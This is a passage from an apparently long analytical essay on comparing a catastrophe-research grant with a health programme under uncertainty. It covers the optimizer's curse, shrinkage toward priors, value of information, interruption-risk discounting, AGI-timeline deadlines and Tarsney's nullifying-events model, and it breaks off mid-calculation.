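Estimation errors are especially harmful when a donor compares many options and picks the one with the highest estimate. An option usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because it was overestimated. The chosen option therefore tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate was unbiased before the comparison. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the builder who wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated the cost.

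Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, simulate a choice among three options whose estimates have the same random error. If the options are truly equal, the one with the highest estimate falls short of that estimate by 0.85 standard deviations of the error, on average. This shortfall is the optimizer's curse. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the shortfall is 0.54 and the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time. If they are three standard deviations apart, the shortfall almost disappears. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a programming error, so it understated the curse.

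The shortfall also grows with the number of options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts it at about two standard deviations for 30 equally good options. Suppose a donor considers 30 research proposals that would each actually save 200 lives per $1 million, and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 300 lives. The top proposal will look as if it saves about 810 lives, close to the 824 calculated for L, although none of the 30 is better than N.

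Gelman (2026) points out in *The optimizer's curse* that the curse need not lead to a bad choice. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the top option is still the best bet, and the donor only expects too much from it. The choice goes wrong when reliability varies. Suppose the same donor also considers 30 health programmes that really save 200 lives each, and the estimates for these have errors of only 30 lives. The best of them will appear to save about 260, so the donor will nearly always choose research, only because its estimates are less reliable.

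An error shared by all the estimates doesn't have this effect. If all 30 research estimates use the same figure for P and it is too high, they are all too high by the same proportion, so their ranking doesn't change. They do still look too good compared with N. Selection can also affect a donor who looks at only one research project, since the project may have come to their attention because somebody estimated that it was exceptionally good.

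### Adjusting an estimate towards a prior

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of GiveWell, made a broader argument of this kind in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He objected to donors who calculate a charity's value from rough guesses and then treat the result as its expected value. Someone who could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit should not walk past because of a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives.

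His simplest example is a choice between two restaurants, one with three reviews averaging 5 stars and the other with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second average more. BeerAdvocate, which ranked beers from users' reviews, formalized this by adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66 to each beer's reviews. By that method, three 5-star reviews give a score of 3.97, and 200 reviews averaging 4.75 give 4.70.

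Charities have no reviews to count, so Karnofsky replaced the imaginary reviews with a prior, which is what the donor believes about options of this kind before seeing the estimate. Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him. Let the prior have mean m and standard deviation τ, and let the estimate be x, with an error whose standard deviation is σ. If both follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, then

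adjusted estimate = (m/τ² + x/σ²) / (1/τ² + 1/σ²)

The combined estimate is an average of the prior mean m, with variance τ², and the new estimate x, with variance σ². Each is weighted by its precision, which is one over its variance. This equals m + B(x − m), where B = τ²/(τ² + σ²) is the share of the gap between prior and estimate that remains. Statisticians call this shrinkage. *Learning Across Experiments and Time* (2025) describes it as a standard baseline for companies that run many product tests, but says it assumes all the true effects come from a common distribution, which often isn't so in practice.

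Karnofsky used the formula to argue that extravagant claims deserve almost no weight. He took a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a claim that an action is worth X, with an error that is also X, which gives an adjusted value of X/(X² + 1). Once X exceeds 1, a larger claim is worth less. A claim of 10 is worth about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001. A donor who instead assumes a 99.99% chance that the claim is false will still accept it if X is large enough.

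An extreme result can be a bad sign in other settings too. *A normative theory of luck* discusses work by Denrell and Liu (2012), who found that the most successful performers can be less skilled than those just below them, because exceptional success tends to occur where early luck compounds. For a donor, an extreme estimate may likewise mainly indicate that the method behind it can produce extreme estimates. Karnofsky's result has the same cause, since he assumes that larger claims have larger errors.

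### How much depends on the prior

Karnofsky's result also depends on assuming a normal distribution, in which values many standard deviations from the mean almost never occur. The costs and benefits of charities vary by large factors, so applying the formula to their logarithms is more natural, as Karnofsky allowed. This changes the conclusion considerably.

If we measure each option as a multiple of N and take base-10 logarithms, 0 means as good as N and 3 means 1,000 times as good. If the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an estimate of 3 has an error with standard deviation 2, then B = 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. The adjusted logarithm is 0.6, so the median is 10^0.6, or about 4 times N, which is more than 99% below the original estimate of 1,000 times N.

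But the rule needs the mean. The adjusted distribution still has a variance of 0.8 in log units, and large values raise the mean far more than small ones lower it:

mean = 10^0.6 × exp(0.8 × (ln 10)² / 2) ≈ 33

L is therefore worth about 33 times as much as N in expectation, or 6,600 lives. Shrinkage has reduced the ratio from 1,000 to 33, but L is still well ahead.

Much of the 33 comes from the prior. The prior alone has a mean of 14 times N, because it allows for rare options that are hundreds of times better. If the estimate had put L exactly level with N, the mean after updating would still have been about 8 times N. The donor's assumptions about what sort of options exist affect the result at least as much as the estimate does.

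The table keeps the same estimate, 1,000 times N with an error of 2, and changes only the prior.

| Typical option, compared with N | Prior standard deviation (log units) | Adjusted median | Adjusted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Equal | 1 | 4 | 33 |
| Equal | 2 | 32 | 6,300 |
| A tenth as good | 1 | 0.6 | 5.3 |
| A hundredth as good | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

With the widest prior, the adjusted mean is higher than the original estimate, so the adjustment makes L look better. N is the better choice only in the last row, where the donor believes a typical research project does a hundredth as much good as N. The upper limit also affects the results. If no option can be more than 100 times as good as N, the 33 in the second row falls to about 11.

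The shape of the prior can weaken shrinkage further. *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing* (2017), which analyses product experiments at eBay, considers the case where true effects have heavier tails than measurement errors, so extreme values are more common among the effects. An estimate far from the average then most likely reflects a true effect far from the average. Nobody knows whether effects or errors have the heavier tails in catastrophe research, but multiplying four guesses can easily produce large errors.

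Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, gives a separate reason to expect overestimates of tiny probabilities. Suppose the true probability is 10⁻¹⁵ and a person's estimate is equally likely to be correct, ten times too high or ten times too low. The average of the three estimates is 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, so someone whose errors are symmetric in orders of magnitude will still overestimate the probability on average. Russell concludes that decision-makers should plan to scale such estimates down. His examples, in a dialogue set in the 17th century, are nets against "miasmic fevers" and a project to build magical machines.

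By the same reasoning, a donor applying the formula should raise unusually low estimates as well as shrink unusually high ones. In the simplest of Russell's models, a person can't tell two equally common kinds of case apart and guesses at random. If half of all research projects had a Δ of 10⁻⁶ and half had 10⁻⁸, and the evaluator's ratings were random, the donor should treat every project as having the average Δ, 5 × 10⁻⁷. That halves the estimate for projects that the evaluator rated highly and multiplies the others by fifty.

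Russell also gives an example with a prior centred on a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, and estimates with an error of three orders of magnitude. He says that an estimate of 10⁻¹² should then fall by a factor of 225. The formula used above doesn't seem to support this. It puts the adjusted median about 590 times below the estimate, but the adjusted mean about 2.6 times above it. Nearly all of that mean comes from the far upper tail, which a simulation could easily miss. His general point still holds. Errors change how large a promised reward must be before an expected-value maximiser accepts a long shot, but some reward is always large enough.

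Several of Karnofsky's readers agreed that estimates needed adjusting but disputed his method. Toby Ord, a philosopher who co-founded the charity evaluator Giving What We Can, said his group had been informally weighting estimates towards a prior since before its launch. He thought Karnofsky had conflated the rule of maximising expected value with how to calculate it. He also denied that the relevant distributions were normal or log-normal. He said even health programmes don't fit, because some do net harm and others save so much money that their cost per life is close to zero. Karnofsky replied that Giving What We Can was still publishing and using unadjusted figures.

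Another commenter, David Barry, worked out how much of the dispute depended on the width of the prior. He started from an estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed it was in the top 5% of true values. If the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, a typical charity costs about $4,500 per life saved, compared with about $260 if they differ only by a factor of 10. He thought the first figure roughly matched GiveWell's outlook and the second that of Giving What We Can.

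In a comment, Amodei read Karnofsky's objection as practical. On his reading, expected value may be the right goal, but explicit calculations of it usually mislead because they are too hard to do well, and heuristics and intuition tend to be more reliable. He thought readers should not dismiss this as a technical point. Karnofsky said he had more confidence in his intuitions than in the formal model. Trusting intuition is reasonable in areas where a person has had feedback on it. It is less convincing for Δ, since nobody has seen which research prevented a catastrophe.

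Adjusting twice for the same uncertainty is also a mistake. If the probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 already take account of how often promising research fails and how often its advocates exaggerate, 824 lives is the donor's considered expectation and needs no further discount. If the 824 came from a spreadsheet of guesses, it is an estimate that the donor still has to combine with a prior. Donors often don't know which kind of number they have been given, so it helps to ask.

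The best way to improve a noisy estimate is to gather more evidence of a different kind. With the original prior, four independent estimates of 1,000 times N would cut the combined error from 2 to 1 and raise the adjusted mean from 33 to about 120. If the four estimates share their main assumption, as two of the published figures for biosecurity do, the error and the discount hardly fall.

### What it is worth to find out first

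Karnofsky also complained that donors who follow explicit estimates have no reason to pay for a sceptical investigation of their favourite option. That is true of donors who treat the estimate as a fact, but those who account for its uncertainty can calculate how much an investigation is worth.

Go back to the case without backfire, where L saves 824 lives. If the donor could learn the true Δ before choosing, there would be a 10% chance of learning that it is 10⁻⁶ and funding L, and a 90% chance of learning that it is lower and funding N:

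(0.1 × 8,000) + (0.9 × 200) = 980 lives

Perfect information is worth the difference, 156 lives. If the donor must pay for it from the same $1 million, and both options scale in proportion to the money, the donor should pay up to about $159,000. A funder with $100 million should pay up to a hundred times as much for the same information, which is one reason for large funders to investigate.

Learning Δ before choosing is worth much more when L might do harm. With a 10% chance that Δ is −10⁻⁶, the donor who has to choose now funds N and saves 200 lives. The donor who can learn Δ first still expects to save 980, so the information is worth 780 lives. This is five times as much as before because the donor can now move the whole grant from N to L in the one case where L is far better, without risking harm in the case where L is harmful.

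Real investigations are imperfect, so suppose a small trial grant gives a promising result in 80% of cases where Δ is 10⁻⁶ and in 10% of all other cases. In the version without backfire, this trial is worth nothing because the donor funds L whatever the result. Even after a disappointing result, there is a 2.4% chance that Δ is 10⁻⁶, which is just enough to keep L ahead of N. A trial that detected 90% of the cases where Δ is 10⁻⁶ would be worth 62 lives, because the donor would switch to N after a disappointing result. In the version with backfire, even the 80% trial is worth 528 lives, because the donor would switch from N to L after a promising result.

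A trial therefore has value only if some possible result would change the decision, and a donor can check this before paying for the trial. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026) cites a 2020 finding that when the quality of ideas has fat tails, so that a few are far better than the rest, firms should spend their testing budget on small tests of many ideas instead of large tests of a few. If research projects vary as much as they do in the microdoom models, the same reasoning favours many small first grants, with larger ones for the projects that do well.

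The analogy holds only as far as the tests measure something relevant. A firm that changes its website can see within weeks whether sales rise. A trial grant can show whether a team is competent, whether its method works on a small problem and whether anyone at a company or in government wants the results. These findings are evidence about R and U, and a clear failure on any of them is a good reason to stop. They give little information about P and may not reveal the sign of Δ. Waiting to see whether the catastrophe happens doesn't help either, since the century will probably be safe with or without the research.

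Informative feedback can also come too late. Suppose the donor could learn Δ exactly by waiting ten years, but the field grows tenfold in the meantime, so the same $1 million achieves a tenth as much. L would then save 800 lives in its best case. A donor who waits would expect to save (0.1 × 800) + (0.9 × 200) = 260 lives, compared with 824 for funding L at once. With these numbers, waiting for a perfect answer is better only if the delay reduces L's value by less than about a fifth. A six-month trial may well meet that condition, but the kind of study GiveWell relies on, which took eight years in Zabel's example, probably would not.

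## The risk that research is interrupted before it pays off

L is credited with 824 lives on the assumption that the research finishes and that somebody can still use the results. A ten-year programme may fail on either count. Interruption risk is the risk that something stops a delayed payoff before it arrives. It can reverse the ranking of L and N, depending partly on how the donor averages over the unknown rate of interruption.

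### What can stop the payoff

Research is most often interrupted because the money runs out. A grant of $1 million pays a small team for a few years, so a ten-year programme needs further grants. Results can also come too late, for example after a company has committed to a design or a government has written its rules. Other researchers may also find the same thing first, in which case the world benefits, but not because of the donor's money.

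The catastrophe may also happen before the research is ready. L does good only in the cases where the catastrophe would otherwise happen. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, spread evenly over a century, and the research takes ten years, then a tenth of those cases come too early for L to help. L therefore loses 10% of its value, or 82 lives, even though the chance of a catastrophe in those ten years is only 0.1%. If the whole 1% falls within the next twenty years, L loses half its value.

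The other causes of interruption also need to be judged by how often they would stop the research in cases where the danger is real. In those cases, the field may move fast and results may quickly become outdated.

The donor's estimate may already include some of this risk. If a donor gave U, the chance that anyone uses the results, a low value because the results might come late, discounting for lateness again would count it twice. From here on, the 824 lives are what L would achieve if nothing interrupted it.

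### Blackbirds, crows and discount rates

Economists and biologists have long used the risk of interruption to explain why people and animals prefer to get rewards sooner. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, traces the idea in economics to John Rae in 1834 and to Menahem Yaari, who built it into a model of saving in 1965. In behavioural ecology, Stevens (2010) lists it among the standard reasons to discount the future, since something may interrupt a reward before anyone can consume it.

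Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, give the example of a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen. A flock of crows may arrive first and eat all the berries, ripe or not. If the crows arrive at a constant hazard rate r, the blackbird should value berries that ripen at time T by multiplying their calories by e^(−rT).

The formula follows in two steps. In a short interval dt, a project that is still running has a chance r × dt of stopping. The share S of projects still running therefore shrinks in proportion to itself:

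dS/dt = −rS, so S(t) = e^(−rt)

At a rate of 0.30 a year, for example, 26% of projects stop within the first year and 95% within ten.

The rates of independent causes of interruption add together. If funding ends at a rate of 0.05 a year, others finish the work first at 0.06 and the results become useless at 0.03, the total is 0.14. Over ten years L then keeps 25% of its value, or 203 lives, which is barely more than N. With these numbers, 0.14 a year is about the highest known rate at which L is still worth more than N.

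The risk of interruption may not be why animals are impatient. In *The discounting-by-interruptions hypothesis*, Henly, Ostdiek and colleagues (2008) varied how often and for how long they interrupted captive blue jays, and the birds' choices did not support the hypothesis. In *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, Takahashi, Ikeda and Hasegawa (2007) asked 31 students in Tokyo how sure they were of receiving money after delays of between a week and 25 years. The students' confidence fell with delay, quickly at first and then more slowly, but their aversion to that uncertainty did not account for how heavily they discounted the money. These findings don't affect the donor's arithmetic, which is correct whether or not animals or people follow it.

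### When nobody knows the rate

Suppose L takes ten years and the donor thinks it equally likely that r is 0.02 or 0.30 a year. The first might describe work at a stable institution, and the second work that depends on one funder with changeable priorities. The chance that the payoff survives is

(e^(−0.2) + e^(−3)) / 2 = (0.819 + 0.050) / 2 = 0.434

and L saves 0.434 × 824 = 358 lives. A donor who averages the rates first gets 0.16 a year, a survival chance of e^(−1.6) = 0.202, and 166 lives. N saves 200, so the first donor funds the research and the second funds the health programme, although they have the same beliefs.

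The first donor is right, because no project faces a rate of 0.16. Out of 1,000 projects, half of each kind, about 409 of the safer ones and 25 of the riskier ones would still be running after ten years, for a total of 434.

The gap between the two methods widens with the delay.

| Years until payoff | Chance of survival, averaged | Lives L saves | Lives at a constant 0.16 | Yearly rate among projects still running |
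|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 824 | 824 | 0.160 |
| 5 | 0.564 | 465 | 370 | 0.075 |
| 10 | 0.434 | 358 | 166 | 0.036 |
| 20 | 0.336 | 277 | 34 | 0.021 |
| 50 | 0.184 | 152 | 0.3 | 0.020 |

Averaged correctly, L stays ahead of N for delays of up to about 36 years. With the average rate it falls behind after nine.

This happens because the riskier projects stop early, leaving a growing share of safe ones. The last column shows that after ten years only 6% of the remaining projects have the high rate.

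Averages can also mislead in the other direction. L's expected number of lives saved is proportional to the chance of survival, so that chance is the right quantity to average, not the number of projects started per success. A survival chance of 0.819 means starting 1.2 projects for each one that finishes, and a chance of 0.050 means starting 20. Averaging 1.2 and 20 gives nearly 11, which would wrongly put the lives L saves at only 77. In fact, 434 of the 1,000 projects finish, so the donor has to start only 2.3 for each success.

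These calculations assume that the research's value is unrelated to its risk of interruption. Most of the 824 lives come from the 10% chance that Δ is 10⁻⁶. After ten years, L would save 51 lives if research that valuable always faced the high rate, perhaps because it matters most where events move fastest, and 664 if it always faced the low rate. As with the correlated factors earlier, this connection can matter more than the choice between averaging methods.

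Uncertainty about the finishing date has much the same effect as uncertainty about the rate. At a known rate of 0.16, research that takes exactly ten years saves 166 lives, but research equally likely to take five or fifteen years saves about 222. Chan and Toyoizumi (2025) point out in *A theory of anticipated surprise for understanding risky intertemporal choices* that expected-utility theory favours uncertain dates for this reason, while people in experiments generally dislike them. A donor who shares that dislike may undervalue research with an unpredictable schedule.

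### Sozou's formula and the lowest rate

Assuming only two possible rates is convenient but artificial. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, worked out what happens when the rate is constant but could have any value. He was trying to explain why experimental subjects discount short delays steeply and additional delay less steeply. Myerson and Green (1995), in *Discounting of delayed rewards*, had found that such hyperbolic curves fit individual choices better than exponential ones.

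As Said (2018), in *Hyperbolic discounting*, explains, Sozou starts from an exponential prior over the rate. Low rates are then the most likely and higher ones steadily less so. If the mean is k, the density is (1/k)e^(−r/k), and averaging the survival chances gives

S(t) = ∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−r/k) e^(−rt) dr

= (1/k) × 1/(1/k + t)

= 1/(1 + kt)

With k at 0.16, the ten-year survival chance is 1/2.6 = 0.385 and L saves 317 lives. L saves more lives than N for delays of up to about 19 years. The interruption rate among surviving projects is k/(1 + kt), which starts at 0.16 and falls to 0.06 after ten years.

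Halevy uses the gamma family of priors, which includes the exponential and lets the donor set the mean and the spread separately. A gamma prior with the same mean and standard deviation as the two-rate example gives L about 290 lives instead of 358. So donors who agree on the mean and standard deviation can still differ by about a fifth in their estimates for L, though here they would all choose L.

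For long delays the lowest possible rate matters most. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, proved this for interest rates, with climate policy in mind. If rate j has probability p_j, its influence on the average at time t is proportional to p_j × e^(−r_j t). Compared with the lowest rate, r_1, that influence is

(p_j / p_1) × e^(−(r_j − r_1)t)

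which shrinks towards zero as t grows. High rates drop out because they leave almost nothing to count. Weitzman also showed that when each possible rate is constant, the effective rate falls at a speed equal to the variance of the rates that remain in play. In the two-rate example the variance starts at 0.0196, so the effective rate of 0.16 at first falls by about two percentage points a year. A donor who was sure of the rate would see no fall at all.

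Under the theorem, the result depends heavily on the lowest rates in the range, which donors know little about. Sozou's prior allows rates arbitrarily close to zero, which is hard to believe of any research programme that relies on grants. If every project faces a rate of at least 0.02 a year and the exponential prior covers only the excess, with a mean of 0.14, L saves 281 lives after ten years instead of 317. The difference is proportionally much larger after fifty years, when L saves 38 lives instead of 92.

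Weitzman's result was controversial for interest rates because an equally plausible argument gives the opposite answer. Christian Gollier compared costs and benefits at the future date instead of today, and found that the effective rate should rise towards the highest possible one. Gollier and Weitzman (2009), in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?*, show that both methods need weights for how much an extra dollar is worth in each possible economy, and that with those weights they agree on a falling rate. The donor who compares L with N doesn't need these weights, because a life counts the same however fast projects fail.

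The formulas also cover results that lose value gradually. Cavatorta and Groom (2019), in *Hyperbolic discounting in the absence of credibility*, model a promised payment that shrinks at an unknown rate, and find that the discount rate falls in the same way, from the average rate to the lowest. Under the expected-value rule, a finding with a 43% chance of being fully useful is worth as much as one that is certain to be 43% as useful.

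### Whether a falling rate makes choices inconsistent

Economists often treat falling discount rates as a symptom of poor self-control. Somebody who discounts hyperbolically may plan to save next year and then spend the money when the time comes. A donor might worry that a falling rate will similarly lead them to plan grants that they no longer think are worth making when payment is due.

Halevy proves that people who maximise expected utility and update their beliefs correctly will stick to their plans as long as their pure preference for earlier rewards is exponential, whatever path the hazard rate follows. Omar Azfar had already shown this for a constant but unknown rate.

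In the running example, suppose the donor can get a 15% better result by waiting two more years. If the choice is between a result today and one in two years, waiting lowers the chance that the research survives by 25%, so the donor refuses. If the choice is between a result in ten years and one in twelve, waiting lowers that chance by only 6%, so the donor plans to wait.

If the project is still running after ten years, the chance that it has the high rate has fallen from 50% to 6%, because a project with that rate would probably have stopped by then. The expected loss from waiting two more years is still 6%, so the donor waits as planned. A donor who kept the chance at 50% would again expect a loss of 25% and abandon the plan.

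Updating doesn't make every use of a falling discount rate consistent. Halevy repeats Azfar's observation that Weitzman's setting, where the discount rate is constant but unknown, leads to inconsistent choices. The likely reason is that survival is evidence about a hazard rate, but the passing of time may not reveal the right interest rate. A planner with the same doubts in ten years would start again from the average rate instead of continuing with the lower one.

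Dasgupta and Maskin go further and argue that Sozou's model can't explain the changes of mind that interest economists. Their example is a person who decides in February to spend seven hours on a tax return on 1 April instead of eight hours on 15 April, then puts it off when April comes. In Sozou's model, each week that passes without the task disappearing lowers the expected hazard rate, so the person should become more determined to do it early. They distinguish two meanings of hyperbolic discounting that are easy to confuse. One compares different choices with longer or shorter delays, and the other follows a single choice through time.

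Their own explanation for the reversal is that a reward may arrive early. The blackbird now chooses between raspberries and a distant blackberry bush, whose fruit is richer but ripens later. It starts by watching the blackberries, partly because they might ripen ahead of time. As the days pass and they don't, early ripening seems less likely, so it is sensible for the bird to switch to the raspberries.

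A research donor can be in the same position. Someone who funded L partly in the hope of an early breakthrough has good reason to reconsider when several years go by without one. L's survival over those years suggests that its funding is stable, but the lack of a breakthrough suggests that the research is less promising than the donor had hoped.

### Racing a deadline

A deadline is a date after which the results are no use, and often nobody knows when it will fall. Suppose research finishes at a constant rate m and the deadline arrives at a constant rate d, independently. The chance that the research finishes around time t, with the deadline still to come, is m e^(−mt) × e^(−dt). Adding this up over all times gives

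P(research first) = m / (m + d)

Equivalently, it is the average time to the deadline divided by the sum of that time and the average time L takes. If L takes ten years on average, the deadline must be at least 3.2 years away on average for L to match N.

Advanced AI is the case where people disagree most about the deadline. In a calculation from April 2026, Hazem expected to have 3.6 working years before artificial general intelligence arrived. If a project aimed at AI risk has the same time on average, and its results are useless afterwards, L finishes first with probability 3.6/13.6, or 26%, and saves 218 lives. For a sceptic who puts the average at 25 years, a round number for illustration, the probability is 71% and L saves 589 lives.

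The short timeline leaves L just ahead of N, but only because a constant finishing rate overstates the chance of early success. It implies that research that takes ten years on average has a 10% chance of finishing in the first year. Most research has to go through stages, which makes very early success rarer.

| Kind of research | Lives saved, deadline 3.6 years away on average | Lives saved, deadline 25 years away on average |
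|---|---|---|
| One step, ten years on average | 218 | 589 |
| Two steps in sequence, five years each on average | 144 | 572 |
| Exactly ten years | 51 | 552 |
| One step, one year on average, half the effect | 322 | 396 |

The pattern of the work determines whether L beats N under the short timeline, but hardly matters under the long one. A donor's timeline also affects which research to fund. The quick project in the last row, which has half the effect, is the best of the four under the short timeline and the worst under the long one.

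A donor who is unsure between the two timelines should average the chances of finishing under each. For the one-step project, the average is 49%, which works out to 403 lives. Averaging the deadline rates instead gives 318 lives, which is too low, and averaging the waiting times gives 485, which is too high. A later section covers whether to split grants between the two timelines.

The formula may also be wrong to give no value to results that arrive after the deadline. Companies will probably keep changing their AI systems after the first general one appears, and some safety results could still be useful then. If late results keep a quarter of their value, the one-step project saves 370 lives under the short timeline instead of 218. For research on pandemics or nuclear war, the arrival of general AI might not be a deadline at all.

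### When somebody else would find it anyway

If other researchers would reach the same result later, L's contribution is the time it saves, and its value depends on how much of the risk falls within that time. Suppose L would produce the result in ten years and others would in fifteen. If the risk is spread evenly over a century, 5% of it falls in those five years, and L is worth 41 lives. If the danger is close enough that half of the risk falls in those years, L is worth 412 lives.

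GiveWell makes a similar correction for other funders, but it can base that correction on what the Global Fund usually does. Nobody has a comparable record of which safety results would have appeared anyway.

Hazem allowed for the possibility that a researcher could be replaced, which is different from the possibility that others would reach the same result. Even if nobody could replace a particular researcher, others may solve the same problem in time.

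Automation could make replacement much more common. AI systems may come to do much of the work in alignment research, which aims to get AI systems to do what their developers intend. If they could repeat today's projects quickly and cheaply before anyone needed the results, those projects would have achieved little. If L is worth 824 lives, it falls below N once the chance of such replacement exceeds 76%. If the other interruptions reduce L to 358 lives, that threshold falls to 44%.

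Automation might instead make some work more valuable. People will need ways to check whether an AI system's research is correct, and may have to develop them before they can trust the system to help. Suppose automated research would lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and a project today makes that research 0.01% more effective. Then Δ is 10⁻⁷ and the project saves 800 lives, about as many as L does without any interruption. The inputs are invented, but the example shows that a tiny improvement to a large later effort can save as many lives as a direct result.

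It seems reasonable, then, to favour work that has to come first, such as methods for checking results, over work that automated researchers could easily redo. This argument is weaker if the checking methods are also easy to automate, or if they would work only on today's systems.

Automation may also bring the deadline forward. If it doubles both the speed of safety research and the speed at which dangerous systems arrive, m and d both double and m/(m + d) stays the same. Safety research benefits only if automation speeds it up more than it speeds up the work that creates the danger. Under the short timeline, doubling m alone would raise L from 218 lives to 345, while doubling d alone would cut it to 126.

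### What an early catastrophe does to N

N produces its benefits soon, so it avoids most of these problems. But an early catastrophe would also kill the people N saves, which is partly why Hazem discounted donations. This loss appears only if we count years of life, because a child who survives malaria and dies in a catastrophe ten years later still counts as one life saved.

Suppose each of the 200 people whom N saves would live another 60 years if no catastrophe occurred. A 1% chance of catastrophe spread over a century reduces the expected years of life saved by about 0.3%, which is too little to matter. A 25% chance of catastrophe in exactly ten years reduces them by 21%, making N worth about as much as giving 158 people the full 60 years.

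A donor who thinks the risk is that high should usually raise the estimate for L by far more, because Δ grows with the risk. But the research has to be ready in time. If it takes twelve years and the danger comes in ten, L saves nobody from that danger, while N still provides the equivalent of 158 full lives.

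## Later events that cancel the benefit

Research that finishes in time and prevents a catastrophe can lose much of its value later. If it stops a pandemic in 2080 and a war ends humanity in 2200, it has gained 120 years of civilisation, whereas the figure of 10¹⁴ future lives assumes a million years. The later war does not reduce L's 824 lives, because those people are alive now and nearly all of them will have died of other causes by 2200. But donors who also count future generations need to know how long a rescued civilisation would last.

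Suppose 10 billion people live in each century, as in the restricted estimate, and civilisation faces a constant hazard rate of r per year. Civilisation then lasts 1/r years on average. The table counts only future people.

| r, per year | Average duration | Future lives | Break-even Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 100 years | 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10⁻³ | 1,000 years | 10¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 years | 10¹² | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
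| 10⁻⁶ | 1 million years | 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10⁻¹² |

At a risk of 1% a year, the threshold is close to the one in 40 million that applies when only present people count. Counting future people makes L overwhelmingly better only if r is low, and Tarsney calculates how low it has to be.

### Nullifying events

Tarsney asks whether longtermism, the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on effects on the far future, is still plausible given how hard those effects are to predict. He compares public health (N), which yields 10,000 QALYs, with pandemic research (L). He ignores L's benefits over the next thousand years and counts only those from the year 3022 on.

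L aims at a target state in which the part of the universe reachable from Earth contains an intelligent civilisation. In this model, Δ is how much L raises the probability that the target state holds in 3022. This is smaller than Δ in the running example because another catastrophe may strike before then.

An exogenous nullifying event is a later event after which it no longer matters whether L succeeded. "Exogenous" means that the choice between L and N does not affect its probability. A negative event destroys civilisation, for example through war or an engineered disease. A positive event creates a civilisation where none existed. Suppose a pandemic wipes out humanity and another intelligent species evolves on Earth 20 million years later. From then on there is a civilisation whether or not L prevented the pandemic, so the benefit of L is limited to those 20 million years.

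The rate r covers both positive and negative events. Tarsney thinks it safe to assume that positive events happen no more than once in a million years on average, and plausible that negative ones happen no more than once in a hundred years. He sees no clear reason to rule out rates so low that these events can be ignored until the last stars burn out. The rate is hard to estimate partly because another civilisation might arrive from elsewhere, and plausible estimates of how often civilisations arise span more than 200 orders of magnitude.

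He keeps r constant, partly for simplicity and partly to avoid favouring L. New risks may replace those that humanity learns to control, so the danger may not decline, though many people expect it to. A century ago, hardly anyone could have imagined the risks that most worry people now.

### If humanity stays on Earth

In the steady-state model, humanity never settles other stars and each year of civilisation has the same value, y:

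EV(L) = Δ × y × ∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) dt

T is the time when Earth becomes uninhabitable, which Tarsney sets at 500 million years. The term e^(−rt) is the chance that no nullifying event has happened by time t. The chance that a civilisation exists at time t would be the wrong quantity, because L's success counts only while it still makes a difference.

Unless r is extremely small, the integral is close to 1/r. Tarsney sets Δ at 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ and y at 6 billion QALYs, which is 6 × 10⁵ times what N achieves. L and N are then equal when

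2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 × 10⁵ / r = 1

r = 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ a year

L beats N only if nullifying events happen less often than about once every 80 million years. This condition is very demanding, since new intelligent species might evolve more often than that. Even if r, the rate of nullifying events, were zero, L would be only six times as good as N, because Earth would eventually become uninhabitable.

Most of this pessimism comes from Δ. Tarsney conservatively assumes that if humanity spent all its working time for the next thousand years on survival, its chances of surviving would improve by at least one percentage point. Five billion people working 2,000 hours a year for 1,000 years supply 10¹⁶ hours. A $1 million grant pays for ten people for a year, or 20,000 hours, which is 2 × 10⁻¹² of the total. Multiplying that share by 0.01 gives a Δ of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

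He calls the result almost certainly far too pessimistic. It ignores diminishing returns, so it understates the effect of the next million dollars. Money spent early also has more time to reduce risk, since a grant made in 2500 can't prevent a catastrophe in 2100. Jones's baseline, the lowest of the published estimates in the earlier table, is about 4,500 times higher. With Δ at 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, L would save 0.00016 of a life among people now alive.

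The threshold for r rises in proportion to both Δ and y. If Δ is 10⁻¹⁰, which is still near the bottom of the published range, L beats N as long as nullifying events come less than once in 17,000 years. If each year of civilisation is also worth 100 times as much as now, because more people live in the solar system or live better, then

10⁻¹⁰ × 6 × 10⁷ / r = 1

r = 0.006 a year

At that rate, a nullifying event has about a 45% chance in any century, and L would still break even. The original threshold of 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ therefore applies only to a donor who is extremely pessimistic about what research can do.

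### If humanity settles other stars

Tarsney's other model, which he calls the cubic growth model, assumes that people eventually spread outward from Earth in all directions at a constant speed, s. After t years they occupy a sphere of radius st, and the number of stars inside it is

(4/3) × π × (st)³ × d

where d is the number of stars per unit of volume. If each star supports the same population on average, the value of civilisation grows with the cube of time. At a tenth of the speed of light, settlers would have reached about 92 stars after 1,000 years and 92,000 after 10,000. Tarsney assumes 300 million people per star.

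The integral of t³e^(−rt) over all future time is 6/r⁴. With the same Δ as before, and ignoring the small contribution from Earth, L is worth about

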